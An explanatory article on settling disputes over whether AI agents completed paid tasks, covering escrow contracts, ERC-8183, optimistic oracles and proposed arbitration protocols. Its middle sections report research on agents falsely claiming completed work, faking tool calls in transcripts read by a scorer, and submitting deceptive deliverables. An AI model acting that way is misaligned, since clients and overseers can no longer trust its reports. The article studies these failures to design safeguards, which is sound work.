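# Dispute resolution for AI agents' work: deciding whether a task was completed

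## What is in dispute when an AI agent says a task is done

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. People and companies hire agents for paid work, and agents can hire other agents. The client is the person or agent that orders a task and pays for it. The provider is the agent, or the agent's operator, that does the task and claims payment. The client doesn't want to pay before the work is done, and the provider doesn't want to work without knowing it will be paid, so they may put the money in escrow, where a neutral holder locks it until a stated condition is met. The condition is usually some version of "the task is complete". The provider is the first to claim that the condition is met, and it gets the money if that claim stands. If the client disagrees, someone has to decide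 whether the task was completed. Developers originally built most of the mechanisms for this to settle questions on blockchains, well before agents were taking jobs.

Suppose a client offers $500 to have 2,000 supplier records cleaned with the client's script. The order requires at least 98% accuracy and a "usable" summary of the suppliers. The provider delivers a file and a summary and reports that the task is done. The client puts the accuracy at 94%, calls the summary useless and refuses to pay.

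In a file of 2,000 records, a 98% target allows 40 wrong records, and a 94% result means 120 are wrong. The two sides may agree about every line of the file and still disagree about whether the work met the target, because the order didn't specify whether to count records or fields. If each record has six fields, and 120 records contain one wrong field each, then 94% of the records are right and 99% of the fields are right.

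### Three kinds of claim

When the provider says the task is done, it is making several claims. One is that the client's script ran on the 2,000 records. Anyone with the input file, the script and the same software can check this by running the script again and comparing the outputs. This doesn't always work (a script that queries a live website may return something different next week), but in principle a machine can check the claim without human judgment.

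Checking the accuracy figure means comparing records with an outside source. To confirm a supplier's address, somebody has to look it up in a company register or ring the supplier, and nobody will do that 2,000 times for a $500 job. They will check a sample instead, which can give the wrong result. Suppose a checker draws 100 records at random and fails the file if five or more are wrong. A file that is exactly 98% accurate will fail about one time in twenty, and a file that is 94% accurate will pass more than one time in four. Checking 400 records, and failing the file if 15 or more are wrong, cuts both error rates to around 1%. But at two minutes a record and $20 an hour, the small sample costs about $67 and the large one about $267, which is more than half the price of the job.

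Part of the claim, that the summary is "usable", needs judgment because no one can settle it by checking a register. A buyer comparing prices and an auditor looking for duplicates want different summaries, and two honest people can read the same page and disagree.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list two properties of tasks that account for these differences. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome, which is easy for mathematical proofs and hard for open-ended research. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference, as with an order for "a compelling logo". They suggest strict yes-or-no contracts for objective tasks, and for subjective ones a human who specifies what is wanted over several rounds of feedback. The supplier job is partly objective and partly subjective,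 as most paid jobs probably are. A mechanism that can only re-run the script could not settle most of this dispute.

How well people agree on a judgment claim is an open question. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects with a mean price of $632.60 and a median of $200. Detailed checklists worked poorly because a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Evaluators instead judged whether a reasonable client would accept the deliverable as the commissioned work, comparing it with a professional's version. They agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

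That level of agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the best agent then passed 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agents have since improved a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to company figures cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). More deliverables should now be close to the line between passing and failing, where evaluators are most likely to disagree.

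### How often "done" is wrong

A client could pay on an agent's report alone, and accept an occasional loss, if such reports were nearly always true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a planning brief for a software team. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to lie. The researchers checked each run's log to see which files had reached the model, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared.

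Of 1,140 runs, 67.9% left at least one file untouched. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. About half explicitly claimed a complete review, and about another quarter did not mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. These rates are for demanding jobs that the researchers designed to stress thoroughness, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

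The figure is lower for ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents and compared each report with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. That count includes minor errors, such as a miscounted to-do list, as well as missing deliveries. But when they classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a user objected, they found that 69% overstated the success of the task.

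Often the work behind the claim was real. In one session the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The request concerned a branch in a contributor's own copy of the repository, but the agent had pushed to the main repository, so it had not delivered the work. Such cases are hard to rule on because nearly everything in the provider's evidence is true.

Agents may report more honestly when someone else can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by eight model families on a simulated customer-service test, in which a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. Agents reported success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 48% of the failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could inspect the state independently.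 Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, it had just 15 false reports, and it also differed from the other domains in other ways.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found across 20,574 coding sessions that clashes between developers and agents became rarer over time, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of those that remained. No payment depended on the agent's report in any of this research. A provider with $500 at stake has a further reason to say the task is done. The client, who already has the file, has a reason to deny it, because a successful refusal lets them keep the file without paying.

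### Why a smart contract needs an oracle

Many proposals for paying agents use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. Xu (2026) gives the usual reasons in *The Agent Economy*. An agent has no legal identity, so it can't open a bank account, courts have little power over it, and minimum card fees of around $0.30 rule out jobs worth a fraction of a cent. In Xu's example, the hiring agent deposits the payment in the contract, the working agent submits a cryptographic proof of completion, and the contract verifies the proof and releases the money. Xu describes the contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system at once.

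This works where a proof exists. In the supplier job, a proof could cover little more than the running of the script. Many computers run the same contract and must all reach the same result, so the contract can use only data already on the blockchain and cannot consult a company register. The provider can post a fingerprint of the delivered file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Anyone can later use the fingerprint to confirm that a given file is the one the provider committed to, but not that the addresses in it are correct.

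So the contract depends on an oracle, a system that supplies a smart contract with information about the world outside the blockchain. The oracle might rely on one company, a vote, a jury or an AI model. The contract pays according to the oracle's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### What prediction markets can and cannot teach

The most comparable large body of experience with disputed oracle answers comes from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens. Someone must declare the result before the contract can pay the winners. As with an agent job, a contract holds money, and its release depends on a sentence in ordinary language that two sides with opposite interests interpret after the fact. Market disputes also put the oracle under real pressure, unlike a laboratory test.

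The most obvious difference is the amount of money at stake. A large market question can hold millions of dollars. If a ruling costs $50, that is 0.005% of a $1 million market but 10% of the $500 supplier job. Xu imagines agents doing millions of tasks a day for fractions of a cent each, and a human ruling on any one of them would cost far more than the task itself.

Market questions also mostly concern facts a stranger can look up, such as election results, prices and match scores. The supplier file belongs to the client and may contain terms that competitors would like to see, so showing it to an open jury could harm the client more than losing $500 would.

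A busy market also has many traders with a reason to object to a false answer, because they would lose money on it. In the supplier job, only the client has a reason to object. If the client is itself an agent that accepts reports without checking them, a false "done" goes unnoticed.

A job's small value also gives it some protection. The cost of corruption is what an attacker must spend to obtain a chosen ruling, and an attacker who spends $5,000 to win $500 loses money. But agents do many jobs. If the same adjudicator rules on a thousand jobs of this size, controlling that adjudicator is worth up to $500,000, and the small value of each job no longer protects it.

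### What every mechanism must supply

Any arrangement for settling the supplier dispute has to fill in the same blanks, whether or not its designers thought about them.

| Part | What it fixes | In the $500 job |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What counts as done | Whether 98% refers to records or fields; who will use the summary |
| Evidence | What material a ruling may rest on | Input file, script, delivered file, run log, a sample of lookups |
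| Challenge window | The period in which someone can still contest a claim or ruling | Long enough for the client to check a sample |
| Adjudicator | Who rules on a contested claim | A person, jury, token vote, program or AI model |
| Appeal | Whether the loser can get another ruling, and at what price | A second reader for the summary |
| Finality | The point after which nobody can change a ruling within the system | When the $500 leaves escrow for good |
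| Payment rule | Who receives what after each outcome | All or nothing, or a split; whether the client may keep a rejected file |

Evidence is harder to establish than the table suggests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records an agent leaves: the plan and the report, which the agent writes, and the log, which lists the tool calls it executed in order. The log is more reliable, but it can still mislead. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers forged a success message from a shopping site, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a product return finished without checking the order status. An agent can also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which investigated an incident in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. METR found clear signs that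 agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Deliverables can mislead too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture job for which GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking bathroom picture produced by an image generator. The actual 3D model was malformed, but a reviewer had to open it to find out.

The simplest adjudicator is an evaluator, a party or program named in advance to declare the job completed or rejected. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for agent jobs, uses one. An optimistic oracle avoids ruling on every job. The provider posts a bond, which is money backing a single claim that the provider loses if the ruling goes against it, and the claim that the job is done is accepted as true unless a challenger contests it in time. A challenger is anyone who formally contests a claim, usually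 by posting a bond as well. Some systems then let the two sides continue in an escalation game, each posting a larger bond than the last to maintain its answer.

When a crowd decides the dispute, voters or jurors lock up a stake, which is money or tokens that secure their honest conduct over many cases. Slashing means taking part or all of a bond or stake as a penalty. Some crowd systems slash those who vote against the majority, on the theory that the truth is a Schelling point, the answer people choose when each tries to match the others without communicating. That theory is plausible when the question is whether the script ran, but it is much less clear what jurors would converge on when the question is whether the summary is usable. Using an AI model as the judge can cost less than using a crowd, but the model makes errors of its own.

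The payment rule affects how hard the parties will fight. If the client owes the full $500 at 98% accuracy and nothing below it, the provider is paid in full with forty wrong records and gets nothing with forty-one, so both sides have reason to spend heavily on disputing a single supplier's address. A sliding scale would give them much less reason to fight over accuracy. But it requires a numerical measure, and somebody would first have to invent one for the summary.

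## Escrow contracts for agent jobs and who may rule on them

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard contract for Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts. Under this contract, a single evaluator would settle the supplier dispute. An ERC (Ethereum request for comments) is a public specification that lets wallets, marketplaces and agents from different developers work with the same kind of contract.

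Each ERC-8183 job has a client, a provider, one evaluator, a price and an expiry time. The contract holds the price in escrow, and only the evaluator can release it to the provider. Nobody can contest the ruling afterwards, as Crapis and colleagues write in their security notes: "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final."

### The life of a job

The client creates the job, describes the work, names the evaluator and sets the expiry. It can name the provider immediately or choose one later, for example after collecting bids.

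| State | Who can move the job on | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client funds the job or rejects it | With the client |
| Funded | The provider submits work; the evaluator can reject; after expiry, anyone can trigger a refund | In escrow |
| Submitted | The evaluator completes or rejects; after expiry, anyone can trigger a refund | In escrow |
| Completed | Nobody | With the provider, minus fees |
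| Rejected | Nobody | With the client |
| Expired | Nobody | With the client |

The provider submits work by posting a short reference to it, such as a fingerprint of the file. The provider sends the file itself separately, and the contract cannot check whether it arrived.

Suppose the $500 supplier job uses the contract, the platform takes 1%, the evaluator takes 5%, and the provider sends the client the file when it submits. The standard mentions only the platform's fee, but the reference contract that Ethereum published with the March 2026 copy of the standard has both fees and deducts them only when the evaluator approves.

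| What happens | Client ends with | Provider receives | Evaluator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator approves | The file | $470 | $25 |
| The evaluator finds 94% accuracy and rejects | The file and $500 | $0 | $0 |
| The evaluator rejects while the work is still under way | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| The evaluator stays silent and the job expires | The file and $500 | $0 | $0 |
| The client is the evaluator and rejects good work | The file and $500 | $0 | $0 |

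The contract cannot split the payment, so an evaluator who thinks the cleaned records are worth $350 and the summary is worth nothing has to award all of it or none. The parties could avoid this by creating separate jobs for the records and the summary.

Under the fee rule, this evaluator earns $25 for approving and nothing for rejecting, while checking even the small sample of 100 records described earlier costs about $67. An evaluator who cared only about the fee would therefore approve without looking. But the evaluator has a reason to check, because the client chose it and may not come back after paying for a bad file.

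### The claim to protect the provider

Crapis and colleagues argue that funding the escrow protects the provider once it starts work, because the client can no longer withdraw the money on its own. This is true when an independent evaluator answers on time, but the standard also allows several arrangements in which it is false.

The client may name itself as evaluator, an option meant for jobs with no third party. It can then reject the job at any point after funding and take back the $500, even after receiving the file. The escrow was supposed to prevent such a withdrawal. A provider might still accept these terms from a regular customer. Suppose each job is worth $50 more to the client than it costs. A client that would otherwise have placed more than ten further jobs with that provider would lose more than the $500 it gained by cheating once. A client agent that can open a new wallet in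 seconds has much less to lose.

An independent evaluator may still never rule, because its server fails or its operator decides that the $25 fee is not worth the trouble. Once the job expires, anyone can trigger the refund, and the client gets its money back as if the work had failed. The evaluator loses only its fee, so a client could pay it $30 to do nothing, and the blockchain record would look the same as after an outage.

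A single expiry covers both the work and the review, so a provider that submits ten minutes before the deadline can lose the money just because the evaluator is slow. The reference contract requires only that the expiry be more than five minutes away when the client creates the job. It also lets the evaluator approve after expiry if nobody has claimed the refund yet, so the money goes to whichever side's transaction is processed first.

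The least visible risk is the hook, an optional extra contract that the client chooses when it creates the job. The job contract calls the hook before and after most actions, and the hook can cancel the action. A hostile hook could let the provider's submission through but cancel every attempt to approve it. When the job expires, the client collects a refund, because hooks cannot block refunds. The provider then receives nothing, even though it did the work and an honest evaluator tried to approve it in time. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to audit hooks, but in this case the provider needs the audit. The reference contract helps by accepting only hooks that its administrator has approved.

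A provider can reduce some of these risks by sending the file only to the evaluator and giving it to the client after payment. If the evaluator stayed silent, the provider would still lose the cost of its work, but the client would not get the file for free. This does not help if the client is also the evaluator.

A refund may not be the wrong default. If the contract instead paid the provider when no one responded, a provider could submit the fingerprint of an empty file and wait for the money. The contract can't distinguish an empty file from a good one, so either default gives the money to one side without checking the work.

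### Draft status and early use

ERC-8183 dates from 25 February 2026, and Ethereum's standards site still listed it as a draft in late November. In March, its text and code did not fully agree. The text requires the client to state the expected price when funding the job, so that the provider cannot raise it at the last moment. The reference contract omits that check and lets the provider alone set the price. Its administrator can also replace the contract's code while it holds people's money, so whether a ruling is final depends on whoever holds the administrator's key.

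Developers have built on the draft anyway. BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK* (2026), a toolkit for agents on a separate blockchain, brought the standard to a test network on 17 March. BNB Chain (2026) moved the toolkit, including its escrow module, to its main network on 18 May. Neither announcement gave the number of jobs or disputes. World Chain, a blockchain built around proof that a user is human, adopted the standard in March. Developers there can restrict the evaluator's role to verified humans, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* (2026).

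In the *ERC-8183* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a participant welcomed the developer mrocker's deployment as the first they knew of in production. Other teams in the discussion were still on test networks. So the contracts already hold money, but there is no public record yet of how they perform when a client and a provider disagree.

### Who can be the evaluator

The contract identifies the evaluator only by a blockchain address. That address can belong to one person, several people who must sign together, or another smart contract, which might check a cryptographic proof, consult an oracle, count a jury's votes or pass on an AI model's verdict. The standard lets the client, who creates the job, choose the evaluator, and the provider can only accept or decline the job.

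A person is the obvious choice to decide whether the supplier summary is usable. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, the developer TMerlini describes a working system in which an agent proposes a transaction and a human is notified, then signs an approval or refusal before a time limit. TMerlini suggests that the same process could drive an ERC-8183 job. The system also records fingerprints of the agent's input and output, so an evaluator can confirm which file the agent produced. The parties can then argue about the file's quality instead of which file it was.

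A human evaluator costs too much for small jobs, however. The developer Bakugo32, whose team runs an ERC-8183 system on a test network, originally charged a percentage for each evaluation, which another participant put at 0.5%. The evaluator gets 80% of each fee and a treasury gets the rest. On the $500 job, the evaluator would get $2, which pays for about six minutes of a person's time at $20 an hour. On a $1 job, the evaluator would get less than half a cent. Bakugo32's team therefore added a fixed fee, which cannot exceed the price of the job, but at these prices the evaluator still practically has to be a program.

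Bakugo32 also rejected a request to let one agent act as client, provider and evaluator, because an agent that judges its own work is only vouching for itself. Independence is also hard to secure when the client picks the evaluator. One proposal in the *ERC-8183* (2026) discussion instead assigns jobs to evaluators by a pseudo-random draw weighted by stake. Evaluators must first lock up a stake and wait through a warm-up period, and they lose stake if their work is consistently bad. According to the discussion, an evaluator called AHM joined this way in April 2026 by staking 100 of the project's own tokens on the test network of Arc, a blockchain run by the payments company Circle.

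Slashing an evaluator's stake for a bad ruling requires someone to establish that the ruling was wrong. ERC-8183 has no stage for that, so staking leaves open who judges the evaluator.

### Paying the provider when nobody objects

BNB Chain replaced the single evaluator with a rule closer to an optimistic oracle. In the first version, holders of the token of UMA, an oracle project, voted on challenged results. The current documentation for BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK* describes a list of approved voters instead. A dispute window opens when the provider submits its work. If the client does not object during the window, the contract treats the work as approved. If the client objects and enough voters reject the work, the client gets the money back.

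This means the provider in the supplier job no longer loses $500 when a third party does nothing. The client has to object, and it has the file and a reason to check it. But an inattentive client now pays for bad work, which is a serious weakness if the clients are agents, since agents often wrongly report success.

Someone must also trigger settlement before the job expires, or the client can still claim the refund. Anyone may do this, so a sensible provider would run a small program to settle its own jobs.

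In BNB Chain's diagram of a job's life cycle, a disputed job is rejected if enough voters vote against it and expires if they don't. The client gets the money back in both cases. If the diagram is right, a client can recover $500 from an honest provider by objecting and waiting, and voters who believe the provider have no way to prevent it. However, the documentation elsewhere describes the votes as changing an approval into a rejection, which suggests that the approval might stand without them.

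### What ERC-8004 adds

A program acting as evaluator needs evidence it can read. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries for agents: identity, client feedback, and validation (checks of an agent's work by someone else). It was still a draft in April 2026.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines a validation registry in which an agent's owner or operator sends a request that names a validator and points to the inputs and outputs to check. Only that validator can answer. It returns a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean failed and 100 passed, and can attach a link to its evidence. The validator might re-run the work, verify a proof or ask a trusted judge.

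The registry holds no money and issues no orders, but an ERC-8183 evaluator could be a small contract that reads the validator's score and releases payment if it is high enough. Unlike a bare approval, this would give the $500 job a public record of who checked the file and what they concluded, though it would not ensure that the check was good. The provider's side chooses the validator, so the evaluator contract needs its own list of trusted validators. If a validator returned 94 because 94% of the records were correct, a contract that passes any score above 90 would pay for work that missed its 98% target.

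A validator can also answer the same request more than once. This lets it mark a result as provisional and later as firm, but a contract that paid out on an early score of 100 could not recover the money if the score later fell to 20. ERC-8004 relies on other systems to pay validators and penalize wrong answers. One developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion has connected the registry to a process in which anyone can challenge a computation and the loser forfeits a bond.

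### Proposals for the missing dispute stage

Several groups have written procedures for disputes between client and provider. The most detailed is the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*), which Stone (2026) published as an Internet-Draft in September. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and publication does not mean the task force endorses it. Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, which would publish the list of approved arbitrators. The draft limits its first version to business customers in the United States and requires a 90-day trial before general release.

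Stone distinguishes between disputes that software can settle using only the records, such as a broken signature or an expired authorisation, and complaints about quality or an ambiguous order, which go to arbitrators.

An agent can flag a problem, but only the person or company behind it, or a delegate they have authorised, can file a dispute. This stops an agent from spending its owner's money on disputes. The flag lapses if they do not act on it within 72 hours for ordinary jobs, or 14 days for the top tier, so a human or a compliance team has to keep up with the agents. To prevent harassment, Stone also limits a party's filings to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. A client with 1,000 jobs a month could file five disputes. Given how many faulty work reports Yang and colleagues found, probably more than one job in 200 would deserve a complaint.

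The supplier job falls in the middle tier, which covers disputes up to $1,000. The client has 72 hours to file and pays a fee of 10% of the price, or $50. A panel drawn from a list of AI arbitrators should rule within four hours. A client who wins gets the fee back. A client who loses forfeits half the fee if it brought new evidence, and all of it if the panel finds the claim frivolous. Ignoring other costs, even a client who would forfeit the full $50 by losing gains on average from filing if its chance of recovering the $500 is better than one in eleven. The fee will therefore deter only hopeless claims. The loser has 12 hours to appeal, for a fee of $75, to a panel of five, whose ruling is final.

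If the panel finds the summary unusable, its ruling overrides the valid proof that the script ran. The proof stays unchanged, and the panel signs a new record that points to it. When software checks the job, it follows the latest valid ruling.

The panel can also divide the money. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a client who wanted Portland, Oregon, but had not named the state. The panel returns $175 to the client and leaves $75 with the seller. The client also forfeits half of its $25 filing fee, so it recovers a net $162.50 of its $250 and has no usable room.

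Under ADRP's sample order terms, the provider gets the money if the client says nothing. But the draft contradicts itself on silent arbitrators. Under its table of settings, the client gets a refund when a panel misses its deadline, while its text recommends holding the money and appointing another panel so that nobody can win by making arbitrators unavailable. The text has the better rule, since an implementer who copied the table would bring back ERC-8183's silent-evaluator problem.

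The similarly named *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) is a draft that mainly defines how agents communicate in a dispute: how they file claims, answer them, submit evidence and receive a signed award. It links each event to the previous one so that later tampering can be detected. The protocol leaves the decision to a dispute service, which can use expert determination, arbitration, mediation or a mixture. If the other side does not answer, the service may rule by default. For the supplier job, the protocol would produce an organized file of evidence, but the client and provider would still need to agree on the service and its rules.

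Kotecha's proposal is also an individual draft, and the October 2025 version expired on 17 April 2026. Kotecha works at Consulate and names its service as the first production deployment. The text refers to enforcement under a "Federal Dispute Act", apparently meaning the Federal Arbitration Act.

The draft's sample panel has two AI judges and one human, and legal enforcement of such awards is uncertain. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for relying too much on AI. An established institution may have an advantage in getting awards enforced, and the American Arbitration Association and its partners have proposed their own protocol, the Legal Context Protocol.

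### Agreeing on the judge in advance

*RFC* (adpoe, 2026), a post on the Ethereum Magicians forum, proposes using an AI judge as the evaluator, with every setting agreed on beforehand. The client and provider sign a Procedure Manifest that fixes the criteria, the AI models, the exact prompts, the number of runs, the admissible evidence, how to combine the verdicts, and who wins if the result is unclear. Either side can run the judge before starting a dispute, so a provider whose summary fails, for example, can fix it first.

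Forum users quickly noticed that the first version did not specify how to combine confidence figures from several runs. It required each judge to report its confidence and applied a default rule if the confidence was below 0.7. The user chugarchugarr gave an example in which five runs returned 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. The mean is 0.81 and the median is 0.69, so two programs could follow the same agreement on the same evidence, and one would pay the provider while the other refunded the client.

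Another user, cedricbrown, had used an AI judge to accept or reject deliveries and reported that repeat runs gave different verdicts in about 4% of cases, mostly borderline ones with half-met requirements. The rate is probably higher among disputed jobs, because people mostly dispute borderline work.

Version 0.0.2, from 14 September, drops the confidence scores and requires all the judges to agree. If they do not, the result is "unresolved" and the party with the burden of proof loses the point. This default rule can therefore decide many disputes. Suppose three independent judges each have a 90% chance of finding the supplier summary usable. All three will do so only 73% of the time, and nearly all the remaining cases will be unresolved. If the provider carries the burden, it loses the point in more than a quarter of such disputes, even though each judge is very likely to find in its favour.

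The person running the judge can also cheat by running it extra times and choosing which outputs to submit. Suppose a judge would call a poor summary usable one time in five, and the agreement takes the majority of five runs. An honest operator gets a pass about 6% of the time. One who secretly makes twenty runs has about a 79% chance of getting at least three passes, and can submit three of them with two failures, all genuine outputs. adpoe proposes numbering the permitted runs before any results exist, but chugarchugarr pointed out that the company hosting the model could still sign two different outputs for the same number. The proposal includes a small program that checks agreements and replays recorded verdicts. It has not yet been used to rule on a live dispute.

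### Circle's plan for Arc

Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, has the most prominent plan. Its Arc blockchain opened to the public in September (Roberts, 2026, *The corporate blockchain wars are heating up as Circle's Arc goes live*). In an October interview, chief executive Jeremy Allaire described a project in which AI and human jurors or arbitrators would review disputed agent work, with some form of staking, before a decision on payment. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) noted that Allaire did not present this as an available service. In November, EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) reported that Circle had outlined plans for an agent sector for Arc.

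Allaire's outline does not specify who chooses the arbitrators or who gets the money if they do not answer. Details like these decided the outcome of the $500 job in the other systems. The independent evaluator on Arc's test network is a separate effort and shows only that the blockchain can run an ERC-8183 job.

### Comparison with card chargebacks

Payment cards have had a dispute stage for decades. A cardholder who did not get what they paid for can complain to the bank that issued the card, and the bank usually credits the money back while it handles the claim. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence. If the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank still disagree, the card network can rule.

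| Procedure | Status | Who rules | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | Draft standard, with contracts in use | One named evaluator | The client can reclaim the money |
| BNB Chain's version | In use | Approved voters, if the client objects | The provider can collect if someone settles before expiry |
| ADRP | Individual draft | AI or human panel | The provider keeps the payment |
| Agentic Dispute Protocol | Individual draft, expired; its author reports one deployment | The chosen dispute service | The service may rule by default |
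| Procedure Manifests | Forum proposal | AI judges fixed in advance | No judge runs, so the escrow's own expiry rule applies |
| Arc plan | Described by Circle's chief executive | AI and human arbitrators | Not specified |
| Card chargebacks | In use worldwide | Banks, then the card network | The merchant keeps the payment |

With card payments, each side loses only through its own silence, since a buyer who doesn't dispute a charge has paid for it and a merchant who doesn't answer a dispute loses the money. Under ERC-8183, the provider goes unpaid if the evaluator never rules, even though the provider cannot make the evaluator answer.

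Chargebacks can be unfair to merchants. Some customers dispute charges for goods they received, and small claims are often too expensive to fight. A customer can dispute a card charge months after the sale because the merchant has a bank account in a verified name, from which its bank can recover the money. Once an escrow contract releases a payment, however, an agent can move it to another wallet within seconds. Disputes over agent jobs therefore have to be settled before the money leaves escrow, or the provider has to put up a separate deposit that it can lose.

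## Bonded claims that stand unless challenged

An optimistic oracle builds such a deposit into the claim by locking the provider's bond until the challenge window closes. Ruling only on contested reports costs much less than paying an evaluator for every job. But somebody still has to check reports that might be false, and a check costs the same whether or not it finds anything wrong.

### How UMA settles a Polymarket question

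Most of the evidence on this design comes from UMA's oracle, which settles questions for Polymarket, a large blockchain prediction market. Suppose the question is who won a baseball game. Polymarket documents the process as follows:

1. Polymarket writes rules that name a source for the result, an end date and the treatment of edge cases. A contract then sends the oracle a request for the answer, usually as soon as the market opens.
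2. After the game, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
3. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out on that answer, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a small reward.
4. A first dispute resets the question. The contract opens a new request, and someone has to propose an answer again, with a new bond and a new window.
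5. A second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's token, who debate it for a day or two and then vote over about 48 hours.

Many first disputes concern an answer that was proposed too early, so a second proposal often ends the matter. UMA's voters still rule on the first proposal, but their ruling settles only that round, and the market's outcome depends on the latest request. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited a new contract connecting the two systems, describes this as deliberate and consistent with the older contract. In principle, a market could pay out on the second answer before the voters rule that the first was right.

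OpenZeppelin also notes that the contract doesn't limit how long a question can stay open. If an ERC-8183 job used this oracle as its evaluator, the job could expire while the question was still open, and the client could take the refund.

Proposing pays badly unless the proposer is nearly always right. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*, a page in a community handbook, puts the reward at $2. A proposer who risks $750 to earn $2 must be right 99.73% of the time to break even, assuming that someone disputes every wrong answer. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reported 99.7% accuracy for the experienced proposers Polymarket was about to put on an approved list, and 85.8% for everyone else. On these terms, the first group would roughly break even and the rest would lose an average of about $105 per proposal. UMA added that some users encourage newcomers to propose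 wrong answers, then dispute those answers for profit.

A successful dispute earns much more than a successful proposal. In July 2025, a minute after a NASCAR race finished, a trader proposed results for 40 markets on it, one for each driver. Other users disputed all 40 because the trader had not waited for the post-race inspection, and UMA's voters ruled the proposals too early even though they named the right winner. Each side had posted $30,000 in bonds, or $750 per market, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. The disputers collected $40,000, including their own bonds, and UMA kept the other $20,000, so each dispute earned $250.

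*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs Polymarket's oracle history from blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. The records contain 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes. The table gives the range of median times across the four contract versions that use resets.

| Stage | Median time |
|---|---|
| Request to first proposal | 2.0 to 8.6 days |
| End of an undisputed window to settlement | 1.4 to 10 minutes |
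| Reset to the next proposal | 5 to 48 minutes |
| Second dispute to settlement | 2.8 to 3.7 days |

The first row is mostly time spent waiting for the event to happen, so it is a poor measure of the oracle's speed. The equivalent in an agent job is the time the provider spends working. Without a dispute, the two-hour window accounts for nearly all the delay after a proposal. Polymarket tells users to expect four to six days in total if there are two disputes.

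The rules can also change while a request is open. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions. A reset question has more than one request, so matching clarifications to requests gave 1,711 pairs. In 83% of the pairs, the clarification came after the request but before the first proposal. In 60 pairs it came after someone had answered a reset question, and in 51 it came after the oracle had settled the request. The data do not show whether any of these late clarifications affected a payout.

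Polymarket does not allow a clarification to change the basic intent of a question. An agent job would need a stricter rule, because the client is a party to the dispute. In the supplier job, the client could decide the case in its own favour by "clarifying" after delivery that 98% refers to records. Requiring both sides to sign any clarification would prevent this.

### The same design for agent jobs

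Tomašev and colleagues recommend a version of this for tasks that are subjective or hard to verify. The provider puts a stake into escrow before starting work. The task counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error discovered after the challenge period can still lower the provider's reputation score.

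In the supplier job, the provider might stake $500 and the client might have three days to check the file. To object, the client would have to post a matching $500 bond in addition to the $500 already in escrow. The bond discourages clients from refusing good work, but it also prevents a client agent from objecting if its budget covers only the price of the job.

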